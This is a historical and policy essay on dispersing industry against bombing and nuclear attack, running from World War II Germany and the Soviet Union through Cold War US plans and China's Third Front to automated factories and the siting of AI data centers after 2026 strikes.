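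Bearing and aircraft production survived and oil production failed, and the record at the Leuna oil plant suggests that the attackers' persistence mattered at least as much as Germany's ability to disperse each industry. After the first raid, several thousand men had the plant partly working again in about ten days. The bombers came back, and the crews repaired it again. Over a year the Allies made 22 attacks and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on the plant, one and a half times what they dropped on the ball-bearing industry in the whole war. These attacks held its average output to 9 percent of capacity. By contrast, the Allies had stayed away from the bearing plants at Schweinfurt for four months, and in the spring of 1944 they suspended the aircraft campaign to prepare for the invasion of France. If they had returned to the bearing plants as often as they did to Leuna, those plants might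 not have had time to disperse.

Three companies made most of Germany's trucks, which left the industry vulnerable even to a short bombing campaign. A single raid in August 1944 permanently knocked out the Opel plant at Brandenburg, and attacks in September and October did the same to Daimler-Benz. The Allies never attacked the third producer, Ford at Cologne, but its output fell sharply after bombing destroyed its parts suppliers and cut its power. By contrast, tank production, which Germany had expanded and dispersed, peaked at 1,854 vehicles in December 1944.

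### What scattered factories came to depend on

A factory that builds whole aircraft on one site needs trains to bring in materials and take away some of its output. If its workshops are spread across a dozen towns, it also needs trains to carry wings, tails and engines between them. Erla, a large manufacturer, was dispersed in this way by the end of the war, and some companies had subassembly shops several hundred miles apart.

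In September and October 1944 the Allies attacked German marshalling yards, bridges, canals and trains far more heavily than before. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in the week ending August 19, 1944, but only 214,000 in the week ending March 3, 1945. The attacks hurt dispersed production especially badly, because finished and half-finished components traveled in loads smaller than a full train, which workers had to sort in the marshalling yards. Coal traveled in larger shipments and kept moving for longer, though by February almost none was leaving the Ruhr. The Survey called the transport campaign the decisive blow to the German economy, and its aircraft division concluded that dispersal had defeated its own purpose by depending entirely on transport.

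Total German output held up fairly well through November 1944 and then fell in nearly every industry. Aircraft plants that bombers could no longer find or destroy ran short of engines and parts. Bombs damaged some furnaces and rolling mills, but steelmaking failed mainly because bombing cut the electricity, gas, water and transport that the mills used.

Strategists and economists would call the railways a bottleneck, a small set of plants or links without which the rest of production stops. Electric power may have been another, but the Allies largely left it alone because they thought the grid could reroute power around any losses. The Survey found that they were wrong, and that German officials had privately feared the Allies would discover how vulnerable the grid was. It estimated that losing 95 power stations would have removed more than half of Germany's generating capacity. Germany had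 moved its aircraft production into about three times as many small plants. Nobody carried out the attack on the power stations, so the claim that it would have crippled war production rests on the Survey's judgment.

The aircraft industry also had bottlenecks that dispersing the assembly halls did not protect. The Survey's aircraft division thought the Allies should have attacked suppliers earlier in the chain of production, such as the forges that made crankshafts, the makers of propeller blades, or the few foundries able to cast complicated parts for jet engines.

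Japan dispersed its aircraft-engine plants later and more hastily. The Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) describes tunnels, roads, rail spurs and power supplies that were not ready when the machines arrived.

### The Soviet move to the east

The Soviet Union risked losing its factories to the German army as well as to bombing. Stalin ordered work on evacuation within days of the invasion in June 1941, although prewar planning had ruled out an enemy advance that deep. Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2008) reports that more than 1,500 enterprises had left by the end of that year and that a smaller wave followed in 1942. *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives 1,523 large enterprises for the two years together, which suggests that historians count the moves slightly differently. Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation involved up to an eighth of all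 Soviet industrial assets. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals.

Soviet arms output fell while factory machinery was being moved by train. In *Barbarossa* (1992), Harrison reports that Soviet factories built more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and barely 1,000 a month in the fourth. In December they met only 24 percent of the plan for aircraft engines. Monthly production of medium and heavy tanks dropped from 540 to 400. The decline came at a dangerous time, during the battle for Moscow, but it was brief. Arms production began rising again early in 1942, and in 1944 the country built about 3,400 aircraft a month.

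Some plants restarted very quickly. The Kharkov tractor factory, evacuated in October 1941, was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. At Chelyabinsk in the Urals, workers slept beside a heavy press that stamped parts for tank turrets and had it running within a fortnight, a job that normally took four to six months. Other factories that had moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because there was nobody to operate them.

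The eastern regions also lacked housing, food, rail links, electric power and sources of metal. Soviet supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, and supplies of some steel products fell by as much as half, mainly because the Germans had captured the regions that produced them. Harrison argues that the all-out rush to make weapons then took so much from the rest of the economy that the arms plants themselves were in danger of stopping. Soviet victories and foreign aid stabilized the situation. The aid supplied about 5 percent of the country's resources in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years.

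If the evacuated Soviet factories had needed few workers, more of them might have restarted in 1942, and the government would have had fewer people to house and feed nearby. But the evacuation worked mainly because the Urals were beyond the reach of the German army and most of its bombers. Relocated factories could stand close together there in large industrial centers. Intercontinental missiles can reach any region, so a country facing them gains little by moving its industry from one cluster to another.

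### Factories and data centers under attack in the 2020s

The war in Ukraine repeats parts of the German pattern, but there is much less evidence. Ukraine makes many of its drones in small, concealed workshops, and both governments keep production losses secret, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much output dispersal has saved. Like the German synthetic plants, Russian oil refineries are large, fixed and hard to divide. Ukrainian drones have struck them repeatedly, and in 2025 the attacks contributed to fuel shortages in some Russian regions and to restrictions on gasoline exports.

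In June 2025 American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound penetrating bombs on two Iranian uranium enrichment sites. Most of the bombs hit Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Early American assessments of how far the attack set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to years, and international inspectors did not enter Fordow in the months that followed. The attack shows that depth alone no longer guarantees safety from conventional bombs, but the public evidence does not establish what happened to the machinery inside.

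Attacks on data centers are better documented, because the owner had to tell its customers what had happened. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, Iran attacked several Gulf states with drones and missiles. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026).

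Cloud companies already practice a form of dispersal by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that one failure does not stop the whole region. Six months after the Iran strikes, AWS said that it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or copies of data that they could still reach.

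Some of the Bahrain damage may have come from later attacks. In March The Stack, a technology news site, reported that only one zone there had gone down. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran announced a cruise missile attack. The wider damage by September is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

Data is far easier to copy to another country than a crankshaft forge, so computing can recover from the loss of a building more easily than most manufacturing can. But the customers who moved still needed machines to run on, which they found in regions that Iran had not attacked. Spare capacity also helped the German aircraft industry recover in 1944. A country whose data centers were all busy, or all under attack at once, could not replace the lost computing power even if its data was backed up.

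In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its design for a 5-gigawatt AI data center, one of the largest outside the United States (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). A network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The new sites are still only planned, and how well they would withstand an attack depends partly on whether they share power lines and cooling water.

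### From conventional bombs to nuclear weapons

The bombs were inaccurate and weak, which helped German industry. Only about 20 percent of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Before the war, the German Air Ministry had limited the size of factory buildings and spread each plant over 30 or 40 acres, so that a few bombs could not wreck all of it. A 300-kiloton warhead wrecks houses across roughly 11,000 acres. Steel-framed workshops and heavy tools would withstand more than houses, but spreading out the buildings of a single plant would offer little protection against such a warhead.

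Separating plants by tens of miles would still help. Concealment would too, if it worked, but an attacker today has satellites with radar and infrared sensors, which might spot a wooden factory that went unnoticed in 1944.

Repair would be harder after a large nuclear attack. The crews at Leuna came from a country that still had working towns, food and trains, and they had days or weeks between raids to work. A nuclear attack could destroy factories, power stations and rail junctions within hours, along with many of the people who would repair them. The German transport system collapsed only after about six months of heavy bombing, and factories kept delivering weapons for much of that time. A nuclear attacker would not have to give the defender that time, though in such a short war factory output might no longer affect the fighting.

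Germany and the Soviet Union also did most of their dispersing after the attacks had begun, when they had seen which plants the enemy could reach. A country preparing for nuclear war would have to finish beforehand, while commercial incentives still favored keeping production together. The German Air Ministry completed a plan to disperse the aircraft industry in 1942, but manufacturers objected to the cost, and the general order did not come until February 1944. Soviet officials had talked before the war of moving arms production into the interior but, as Harrison notes, did nothing because it was always cheaper to expand at existing sites.

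## What became of Cold War plans to move industry out of the cities?

Germany and the Soviet Union moved factories during World War II. After 1945, American scholars and officials considered whether to do the same in peacetime, before an atomic attack. The US government settled for tax incentives, which may have influenced where companies put some new plants. China built a vast industrial base in its interior at enormous cost, while the Soviet Union went on building bigger factories.

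### Brodie's arithmetic

In *Implications for Military Policy*, a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) called the city a "made-to-order target" for the atomic bomb. In 1940 the 199 American cities with at least 50,000 people held about 34 percent of the population and a much larger share of the factories. But Brodie opposed the plans then circulating to break up the cities.

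Some planners favored ribbon cities, long strips with homes and industry spread along them. Brodie supposed that one well-aimed bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square. If the government rebuilt that city as a strip one mile wide and nine miles long, an attacker would need three bombs, but the two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with the rebuilding. Other planners favored cellular cities, which would divide the same nine square miles into nine units three to five miles apart. Brodie did not work out the numbers for that layout. An attacker might have needed nine bombs, but the eight extra would probably still have been far cheaper than nine new towns.

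Brodie's comparison is another cost-exchange ratio, in which the attacker spends money to cancel the defender's spending. *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*, an anonymous memorandum from the same period, supplied figures for it. If the 66 million Americans then living in towns of 10,000 or more were divided among towns of exactly 10,000, there would be 6,600 towns. An enemy could spend $5 billion on twenty plutonium plants, make 1,000 bombs a year, and have one for every town in under seven years. Dispersing the cities would cost about $200 billion and take 25 years, even if the new towns were ten times larger.

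On these figures, the attacker spends two and a half cents on bomb plants for each dollar the defender spends on towns. The figures exclude the cost of running the plants and delivering the bombs, but they also exclude the defender's spending on land, railroads and highways. The author was also arguing for world government, and so had a motive for making dispersal look hopeless. Still, even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of ten, the attacker would spend less than the defender.

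Brodie wanted a few industries to leave the cities entirely. He proposed listing the industries that a country would need immediately in an atomic war, which he thought were a small share of the total. The country would then move these industries and their workers out of the cities and split up the largest plants. Other industry could stay where it was, while suburban building thinned out the population around it.

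Brodie did not expect the relocated plants to supply a long war. After days or weeks of atomic attack, he argued, no country could make arms on anything like the scale of the Second World War, so its forces would have to fight with what they already had. He wanted their arsenals "in caves in the wilderness." If he was right, a remote arms factory would be useful mainly before a war, when it fills the stockpiles, and an enemy would gain less by destroying it once the fighting had started.

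### Plans to rebuild the country

In April 1946 the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller published a plan to empty every American city with more than 50,000 people. It appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which scientists from the bomb project had founded. The bookseller Ptak (2010), whose summary is openly scornful, reports that they wanted to build 20 million homes in ribbon cities across the country and move industry underground where possible. They put the cost at about $200 billion, nearly as much as the United States produced in a year, and expected the work to take ten years. Ptak doubts that the country had enough builders or materials.

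Klein was more optimistic. In a memorandum archived with *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*, he priced the rebuilding of all the main metropolitan districts and other strategic plants at $132 billion in 1934 prices. Of this, $43 billion was for housing, $59 billion for private business premises, and $30 billion for government and nonprofit buildings and works. Spread over a decade, the work would cost much less per year than a third of peak wartime spending on munitions and construction. Klein thought the construction industry, which had done about $11 billion of work in 1942, was already large enough, and he welcomed the program as a way to maintain full employment. He did not try to price what he called the psychic costs, such as the breaking up of established communities.

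The sociologist Louis Wirth gave more attention to those costs in a memorandum from the same file. He estimated that even a minimum program would cost about $15 billion a year for ten years. Limiting cities to 100,000 people would require 286 new ones, and a limit of 50,000 would require 703. Ordinary suburban growth would not serve the purpose, because suburbs stood right beside the old city and depended on it. Wirth hoped that publicizing the cost of dispersal would persuade Americans to support international control of the bomb.

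Several of these writers thought dictatorships could relocate industry more easily. According to a press report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, the physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that relocation would take the United States ten years at $20 billion a year, but the Soviet Union only two or three years. Brodie also expected totalitarian governments to move people and factories more easily than democracies could.

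### The American program

Peter Galison's *War against the Center* (2001) traces how dispersal became official policy. By 1947 Congress had told the National Security Resources Board, a planning agency, to study industrial relocation. Little happened until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began the following summer. In August 1951 President Truman announced a national policy of industrial dispersion.

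The policy applied only to new plants. Companies would build within the same "marketing area," and no region would gain at another's expense. Local governments and businesses would take the initiative, while Washington gave advice. A new plant had to be 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or heavily industrial district, and far enough from other new plants that together they would not form another target. The head of defense mobilization said that a man who had taken part in the bombing of German industry had convinced him this distance was reasonably safe.

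Local officials worked out the boundary. They drew four-mile circles on a map and marked those that contained at least 16,000 workers in defense-related plants, or 200,000 residents. They then measured another ten miles outward from the edge of the combined area. Counting workers was a sensible way to find concentrations of industry in the 1950s, but it would overlook most automated plants.

Companies that complied could write off their investment faster for tax purposes, and the government offered them loans, scarce materials and defense contracts. When industrialists met officials in Washington in September 1951, they wanted to know how much pressure to expect. The officials promised not to harm business interests, reduce productivity or threaten the supply of labor. Representatives from Alabama and Louisiana asked how dispersal might bring them factories from the Northeast, but the marketing-area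 rule largely prevented such moves.

In 1952 a group of universities completed Project East River, a civil defense study for the government. It recommended satellite towns well beyond the suburbs, federal loans for their schools and sewers, and ring roads such as Boston's Route 128 to attract defense industry. Some cities made their own plans. A 1954 report for Milwaukee proposed banning new buildings in the center unless they replaced old ones. The report predicted that opponents would take some of the measures to the Supreme Court.

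By mid-June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the program, and federal officials had approved about 58 local surveys by early 1956. These numbers don't measure how much industry moved because of the bomb. Galison acknowledges that companies and families already had other reasons to leave city centers, including land prices, housing shortages, racial tension and better roads. The interstate highways that Congress funded in 1956 followed some of East River's advice, but their supporters also wanted them for economic reasons.

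American industry remained an easy target. After a simulated hydrogen-bomb attack in the mid-1950s, Time's *Better Defense and Better Business* reported that 15 accurately dropped bombs could have demolished two-fifths of the country's industrial capacity, and that slow progress on dispersal deeply worried the Pentagon. Ben Moreell, a retired admiral who ran the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin, calculated in 1954 that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three-quarters of American steelmaking. The steel industry's advisory council wanted to disperse a quarter of the capacity among smaller, single-purpose plants, at a cost of about $10 billion.

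The federal government never paid for anything on that scale. In *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, Yoshpe (1981) concludes that three decades of work had left the United States with only a marginal civil defense program, and mainly blames the indifference of presidents and Congress. His conclusion is more about shelters and evacuation than factories, but dispersal also depended on support from presidents and Congress.

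### The hydrogen bomb

Politicians also had strategic reasons for doubt. In their RAND study *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, Hitch and Capron (1952) examined what would happen when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. They calculated how many bombs an attacker would need to destroy a single target sturdy enough to withstand any blast pressure below 50 pounds per square inch.

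| Distance within which half the bombs fall | 150-kiloton atomic bombs needed | 25-megaton hydrogen bombs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5,500 feet | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 8,000 feet | 18.5 | 1.2 |

If Soviet bombing was inaccurate, a solidly built factory standing alone might have taken 18 atomic bombs to destroy. A hydrogen bomb would probably have destroyed it even if it missed by more than a mile. Moving a factory away from other targets still made the attacker use an additional bomb, but seldom more than one. These bomb counts are averages, roughly one divided by the probability that a single bomb destroys the target, so they do not guarantee destruction.

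The larger bomb also undermined the ten-mile rule. By Hitch and Capron's figures, a 25-megaton explosion would collapse all housing within seven miles and do extensive damage well beyond. One bomb could therefore wreck the housing around two plants nearly 14 miles apart if it fell midway between them.

Heavy industry consisted of so few plants that spacing them out would have helped very little. Hitch and Capron listed 72 Soviet plants that accounted for at least 80 percent of the country's capacity in steel, aluminum, petroleum, aircraft engines and airframes. Some stood so close together that an attacker could destroy all 72 with fewer than 60 bombs, but even if every plant had stood alone, the attacker would have needed only 72. In the United States, 42 plants made 80 percent of the steel, and fewer than ten made nearly all the aircraft engines. To make an attacker need many more bombs,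 a government would have had to replace large plants with many small ones.

Hitch and Capron distinguished general dispersal, which would move whole cities, from selective dispersal, which would move military bases and a few critical plants. They rejected general dispersal for three reasons. If the country devoted everything it produced beyond current consumption to dispersal, by 1960 it would have a dispersed economy somewhat smaller than the existing one. An enemy could respond by choosing other targets or building more bombs, which were apparently cheap. Finally, the government would have to decide from Washington where every plant went or frighten people into moving, and Hitch and Capron found neither acceptable in a democracy.

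Like Brodie, they preferred stockpiles. They estimated that American forces would have about $100 billion worth of equipment by 1955, and proposed adding enough supplies to keep them fighting for a year or two without new production. A protected reserve would be useful whichever factories the enemy destroyed. They made an exception for equipment that soon becomes obsolete, such as electronics and perhaps combat aircraft, for which dispersed or underground factories might be better. They had not studied the cost of a reserve in detail and called their view of it tentative.

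The hydrogen bomb strengthened one argument for dispersal, because it would kill far more of the people near an urban factory than an atomic bomb would. Hitch and Capron estimated that an attack on Soviet steel, aluminum and petroleum plants would kill about 10 million people. An attacker who spared a few plants near large cities could cut that to about 7 million and still destroy nearly 80 percent of capacity. A government could therefore save lives by moving such plants, even if they were still destroyed, unless the enemy wanted to kill civilians anyway.

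### China's Third Front

China carried out the kind of program that American planners had rejected. In April 1964 its General Staff reported that most Chinese industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, within reach of air raids or a nuclear strike. Mao Zedong responded by proposing a heavy-industrial base in the southwest to which the country could retreat, as Covell Meyskens describes in *Mao's Third Front* (2020). Deng Xiaoping and other leaders had planned to invest in farming and the coast. They firmly backed Mao only in August, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident off Vietnam made war with the United States seem close.

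The Chinese government ordered planners to disperse key factories, put them near mountains and hide them, sometimes in caves. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) quotes this rule and reports that the Third Front program took nearly 40 percent of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980. According to *Proletarian China*, the first wave included the steel town of Panzhihua, a weapons complex in the mountains around Chongqing, and railroads linking the southwestern provinces. The Cultural Revolution interrupted the work in late 1966. A second wave began in 1969, when tension with the Soviet Union was at its height.

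The Chinese Communist Party mobilized roughly 15 million workers and moved nearly 400 state enterprises from coastal cities. *Third Front (China)*, an encyclopedia article, gives a cost of 205 billion yuan and a total of more than 1,100 large and medium-sized projects, whereas Meyskens gives a cost of 20.5 billion yuan. The higher figure is much more plausible, because a Chinese economist lamented in the early 1980s that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the program.

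Barry Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) explained that Chinese planners wanted a self-sufficient industrial base that could serve as a strategic reserve in a war. His *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* (2024) found that many plants had produced nothing and that many others had made only tiny batches, essentially by hand. The No. 2 Auto Works received some of China's best workers and machines but was scattered among mountain valleys in Hubei province. By Naughton's account, it made very few trucks there, and the whole enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan. An electronics base in Guizhou province moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital and much of its work to Shenzhen, on the coast. Building the railroad between Chengdu and Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the route.

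Naughton concludes that Third Front plants never gave China any concrete military benefit. Nobody attacked Chinese industry in those years, so the plants were never needed as a wartime reserve, and any contribution they made to deterring an attack would be hard to detect. But they produced little even in peacetime, when the trains were running, and would probably have produced even less in a nuclear war.

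The program did not separate China's industry from its cities, either. Dill and Sagan's account of US targeting shows that more than half of the country's industry was still in 25 urban areas when American planners drew up targets in the 1970s. Some of those cities may have been in the interior, and some of their factories may have been part of the Third Front.

### Bigger factories in the Soviet Union

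Soviet leaders could have ordered a similar program. They had moved more than 1,500 enterprises during World War II, and a Soviet civil defense textbook recommended dispersing industry to protect it against weapons of mass destruction. Yet *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 American study, found little evidence that Moscow had adopted dispersal as a national policy. It said Soviet industry appeared "more concentrated than ever." Its main example was the truck and auto complex on the Kama River, which covered an area the size of Manhattan and made about a fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles.

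The researchers inferred that Soviet planners had put efficiency and economies of scale ahead of civil defense. They noted that the United States had no policy of decentralization either, and that some observers took this neglect as a sign that policymakers in both countries thought nuclear war very unlikely. The Kama plant also counts against the prediction that dictatorships would disperse industry more readily, because the Soviet government had the power to disperse its factories but saw more benefit in building a giant one.

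### Which obstacles would automation weaken?

None of these planners considered factories without workers, so any claim about how automation would have changed their conclusions is a guess. The obstacles to their plans fall into five groups: labor, transport, economies of scale, land values and politics.

Of the obstacles to dispersal, automation would most weaken the need for labor. A third of Klein's estimate was for housing, and part of the rest was for the shops, offices and public buildings that residents need. Brodie assumed that workers would follow the critical plants, which would have turned each new site into a small town where an attack would kill many people. In 1951 the need for workers also kept American dispersal within commuting distance of the old cities. A plant that needed only a few technicians could go much farther away. But it would still have to be built, and much of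 the Third Front's workforce were construction crews. Automation would reduce the need for those crews only if machines also did much of the building.

Transport would remain difficult. Wirth expected that planners would have to move transport along with people and industry, and called the railroad network the most important and difficult part of the problem. The steel industry's advisers wanted three means of transport at every dispersed plant. Driverless trucks and trains might cut the cost of running such a network, but the government would still have to lay the track, build the bridges and string the power lines. An enemy can attack those too, as happened when Germany dispersed its aircraft industry. Data centers would have less trouble with transport than steelworks because they ship almost nothing, but they need a lot of electricity.

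Automation could either weaken or strengthen economies of scale. It might eliminate much of the extra labor that small plants had needed in wartime Germany. But blast furnaces and chemical plants are large for reasons that have little to do with labor. A bigger vessel needs less steel in its walls and loses less heat for each ton it holds. Automation also replaces wages with expensive machinery. A company can cut its wage bill when orders fall, but it has to pay for the machinery regardless, so it has a stronger reason to keep one large plant busy than to build ten small ones. Wirth's warning that heavy industry could not operate economically below a certain size would still apply today.

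Falling land values would probably be a smaller problem than in Wirth's plan. Wirth expected billions of dollars in property values to disappear as people and businesses left, because urban land is valuable for its location and free land elsewhere would not make up for the loss. He added that owners would object, even though the country would lose no real wealth. If only the factories leave, most homes and shops would keep their neighbors and customers. Cities would still lose tax revenue from the factories, and property values could fall if automation put many residents out of work.

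Automation would solve only part of the political problem. Wirth thought the government would need almost total control over where people and industries could go, and would have to keep it indefinitely to stop them from gathering again. He expected this to require constitutional changes or a lasting state of emergency. Automation would leave fewer people to move, so a government would need much less coercion. But it would still have to stop companies from clustering wherever power was cheap and roads were good, because a group of automated plants in a desert is as convenient a target as an industrial suburb. Regions would also keep competing for the plants and their tax revenue.

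Overcoming all five obstacles would make dispersal cheaper but not necessarily worthwhile, because the attacker's costs matter too. Without the housing, Klein's estimate falls to $89 billion. That is still about eighteen times the $5 billion an enemy would have to spend on bomb plants, according to the anonymous memorandum's figures. Counting the attacker's bombers and missiles would narrow the gap, since they often cost more than the weapons they carry. But an attacker with automated factories could build those more cheaply too.

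## How far can automated production leave the cities?

In the 1950s American planners kept new factories within commuting distance of the old cities because the plants needed workers. Some factories now run with few people on the floor, and companies are planning large data centers in the countryside, but most production has so far stayed in metropolitan areas.

### What metropolitan areas produce

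In 2024 metropolitan areas accounted for 90.8 percent of US output, 88.2 percent of jobs and 86.4 percent of the population, according to the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *US Metro Economies Annual Report* (2025). Gowder, writing for the American nonprofit SSTI, reports that factories in metropolitan areas contributed nearly $2 trillion to output in 2023, measured in 2017 dollars. Factories in micropolitan areas, which surround towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people, contributed $329 billion. Metropolitan areas therefore produced roughly 85 percent of the combined manufacturing output, close to their share of the population.

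These figures overstate how much industry an attacker could destroy by bombing city centers. An American metropolitan area includes surrounding places from which many people commute to its core, so a "metropolitan" factory may be thirty miles from downtown.

Most metropolitan output is not manufacturing. The largest sector is finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing, and professional and business services came second in every year from 2001 to 2023 except 2007. Software in a distant data center might eventually do much of the work of a bank, a law firm or an accounting office, and production could then leave a city without anyone building a factory elsewhere. But real estate output is largely rent, including the rent statisticians attribute to homeowners, and that value stays where the homes are. Hospitals and restaurants must also be near their patients and customers. These categories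 are too broad to give a reliable figure for the share of urban output that could leave.

American factory jobs were already shifting slowly outward before the current wave of automation. Brookings' *Locating American Manufacturing* (2017) found that, within the larger metropolitan areas, central counties lost 33.9 percent of their manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010 and outlying counties lost 29.3 percent, so the balance between them changed little.

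Manufacturing outside the big cities also tends to stay near smaller ones. In 2020, manufacturing provided 18.3 percent of jobs in nonmetropolitan regions near a mid-size city but 10.9 percent in remote rural regions, according to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. More recently, over four-fifths of the growth in American manufacturing jobs occurred in 354 of the country's 3,143 counties, according to EIG's *Most recent manufacturing job gains are fading*. Job counts will become a poorer guide to where goods are made as plants automate, because an automated plant can add a lot of output but hardly any jobs.

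### Factories with the lights off

A dark factory is a plant that keeps producing with nobody on the floor, a practice also called lights-out manufacturing. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, runs a well-known one on the northeastern outskirts of Beijing that makes folding smartphones. Its 11 production lines turn out a phone about every three seconds, day and night, New Atlas reports. At that rate, the 80,000-square-meter building makes about 10 million phones a year.

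Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said that the company had automated all of the plant's "key processes," so people may still work on the others. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* defines a dark factory as one with "little or no human presence" on the production floor, but technicians still have to maintain the machines. Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robot technicians in 2024, according to IMPO's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*.

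Heavy industry also uses automated lines. *Visiting "Dark Factories"* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a machine-tool plant in Shenyang where driverless carts carry parts to more than ten large machining centers. A workshop director said that one person used to run one or two machines at most, and that the automated line had raised productivity by 50 percent. If productivity here means output per worker, the plant still needs two-thirds as many people as before to make the same amount.

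At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean the machinery while staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometers away. This protects the staff from dust and accidents, but not from nuclear attack. A 300-kiloton warhead exploding over the plant would severely damage ordinary masonry houses nearly four kilometers away.

Wu and Hong also report that China has more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories and over 500 in a higher "excellence" category. Factories earn these grades for digital equipment in general, so the grades do not show how many could run without people.

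*Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) explains that unattended production works best when a plant makes large numbers of the same thing. Machines that cut one part for weeks can run overnight by themselves. Frequent changes of product cause trouble, and so can a single fixture that drifts out of position. Companies with long, predictable production runs can recover the cost of the extra sensors and inspection equipment, but workshops with short runs rarely can. This makes arms production harder to automate, because countries usually build far fewer missiles and warships than phones. Better AI could help by handling more of the unexpected variation.

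Maintenance also requires people nearby. An unattended plant needs systems that predict breakdowns, but Singh reports that most companies' efforts are still pilot projects or narrow uses such as spotting unusual readings. Many systems can display a fault but can't act on it, so someone has to be in the building to read the display and respond.

A plant with no workers on the floor would still depend on other places, because automation does little to shorten supply lines. Xiaomi's factory needs screens, chips and cameras, and its products have to reach a port or an airport, so the edge of a capital city full of engineers is a convenient location. An ore plant can be built near a remote mine, but its output has to be shipped to a steelworks.

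### Where companies build data centers

Data centers are better suited to remote sites because they employ few people for their cost and send their product out by cable. Pew Research Center's *most planned data centers in the U.S. are in rural areas* shows that in February 2026, 87 percent of operating American data centers were in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones were in rural areas. The planned group includes land that companies are holding for later use.

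The United States has more than 3,000 operating data centers and plans for roughly 1,500 more, according to ConstructConnect's *Pew Research*, a summary for the building industry. If companies built all of these, about seven in ten American data centers would still be urban, and the share of Americans living within five miles of one would rise from 38 to 42 percent. Rural data centers are not necessarily remote, either. The Daily Yonder, which covers rural America, notes that Pew's definition of "rural" is slightly broader than its own.

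Most of these data centers are ordinary ones, while AI computing is concentrated in far fewer places. *Data centers*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles using satellite images and building permits, covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The five largest have 28 percent of that capacity. The biggest, Colossus 2, can draw 1,246 megawatts and is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. Of the other four, one is near Atlanta and one is near Columbus, while those at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Abilene, Texas, are well away from a large city.

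Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Hitch and Capron counted 72 plants with at least 80 percent of Soviet capacity in several heavy industries in 1952. AI computing looks less concentrated than that, but the comparison is loose because Epoch has not found every large site, so the 86 largest may well hold more than 44 percent.

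Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the present capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch considers its power estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time.

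China has large sites in the interior, but the one Epoch AI has studied most closely is small by American standards. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a 170-megawatt data center near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. In early November, Epoch estimated the center's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

Companies choose data center sites mainly by how soon they can get electricity. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this matters more than energy prices or taxes, and a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Many new sites therefore cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber-optic networks. Several data centers that look separate on a map might depend on the same substation or gas pipeline, which would then be a bottleneck.

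### Local opposition

Companies that moved to the countryside have met opposition there too. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts votes in thirteen states, probably because it includes other kinds of measures.

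Many of the measures came from the kind of small places that companies had been turning to. In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to keep out very large data centers, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses on construction, and the governor-elect of Texas demanded one during the campaign. Texas has 15 of the AI data centers that Epoch covers, more than any other state.

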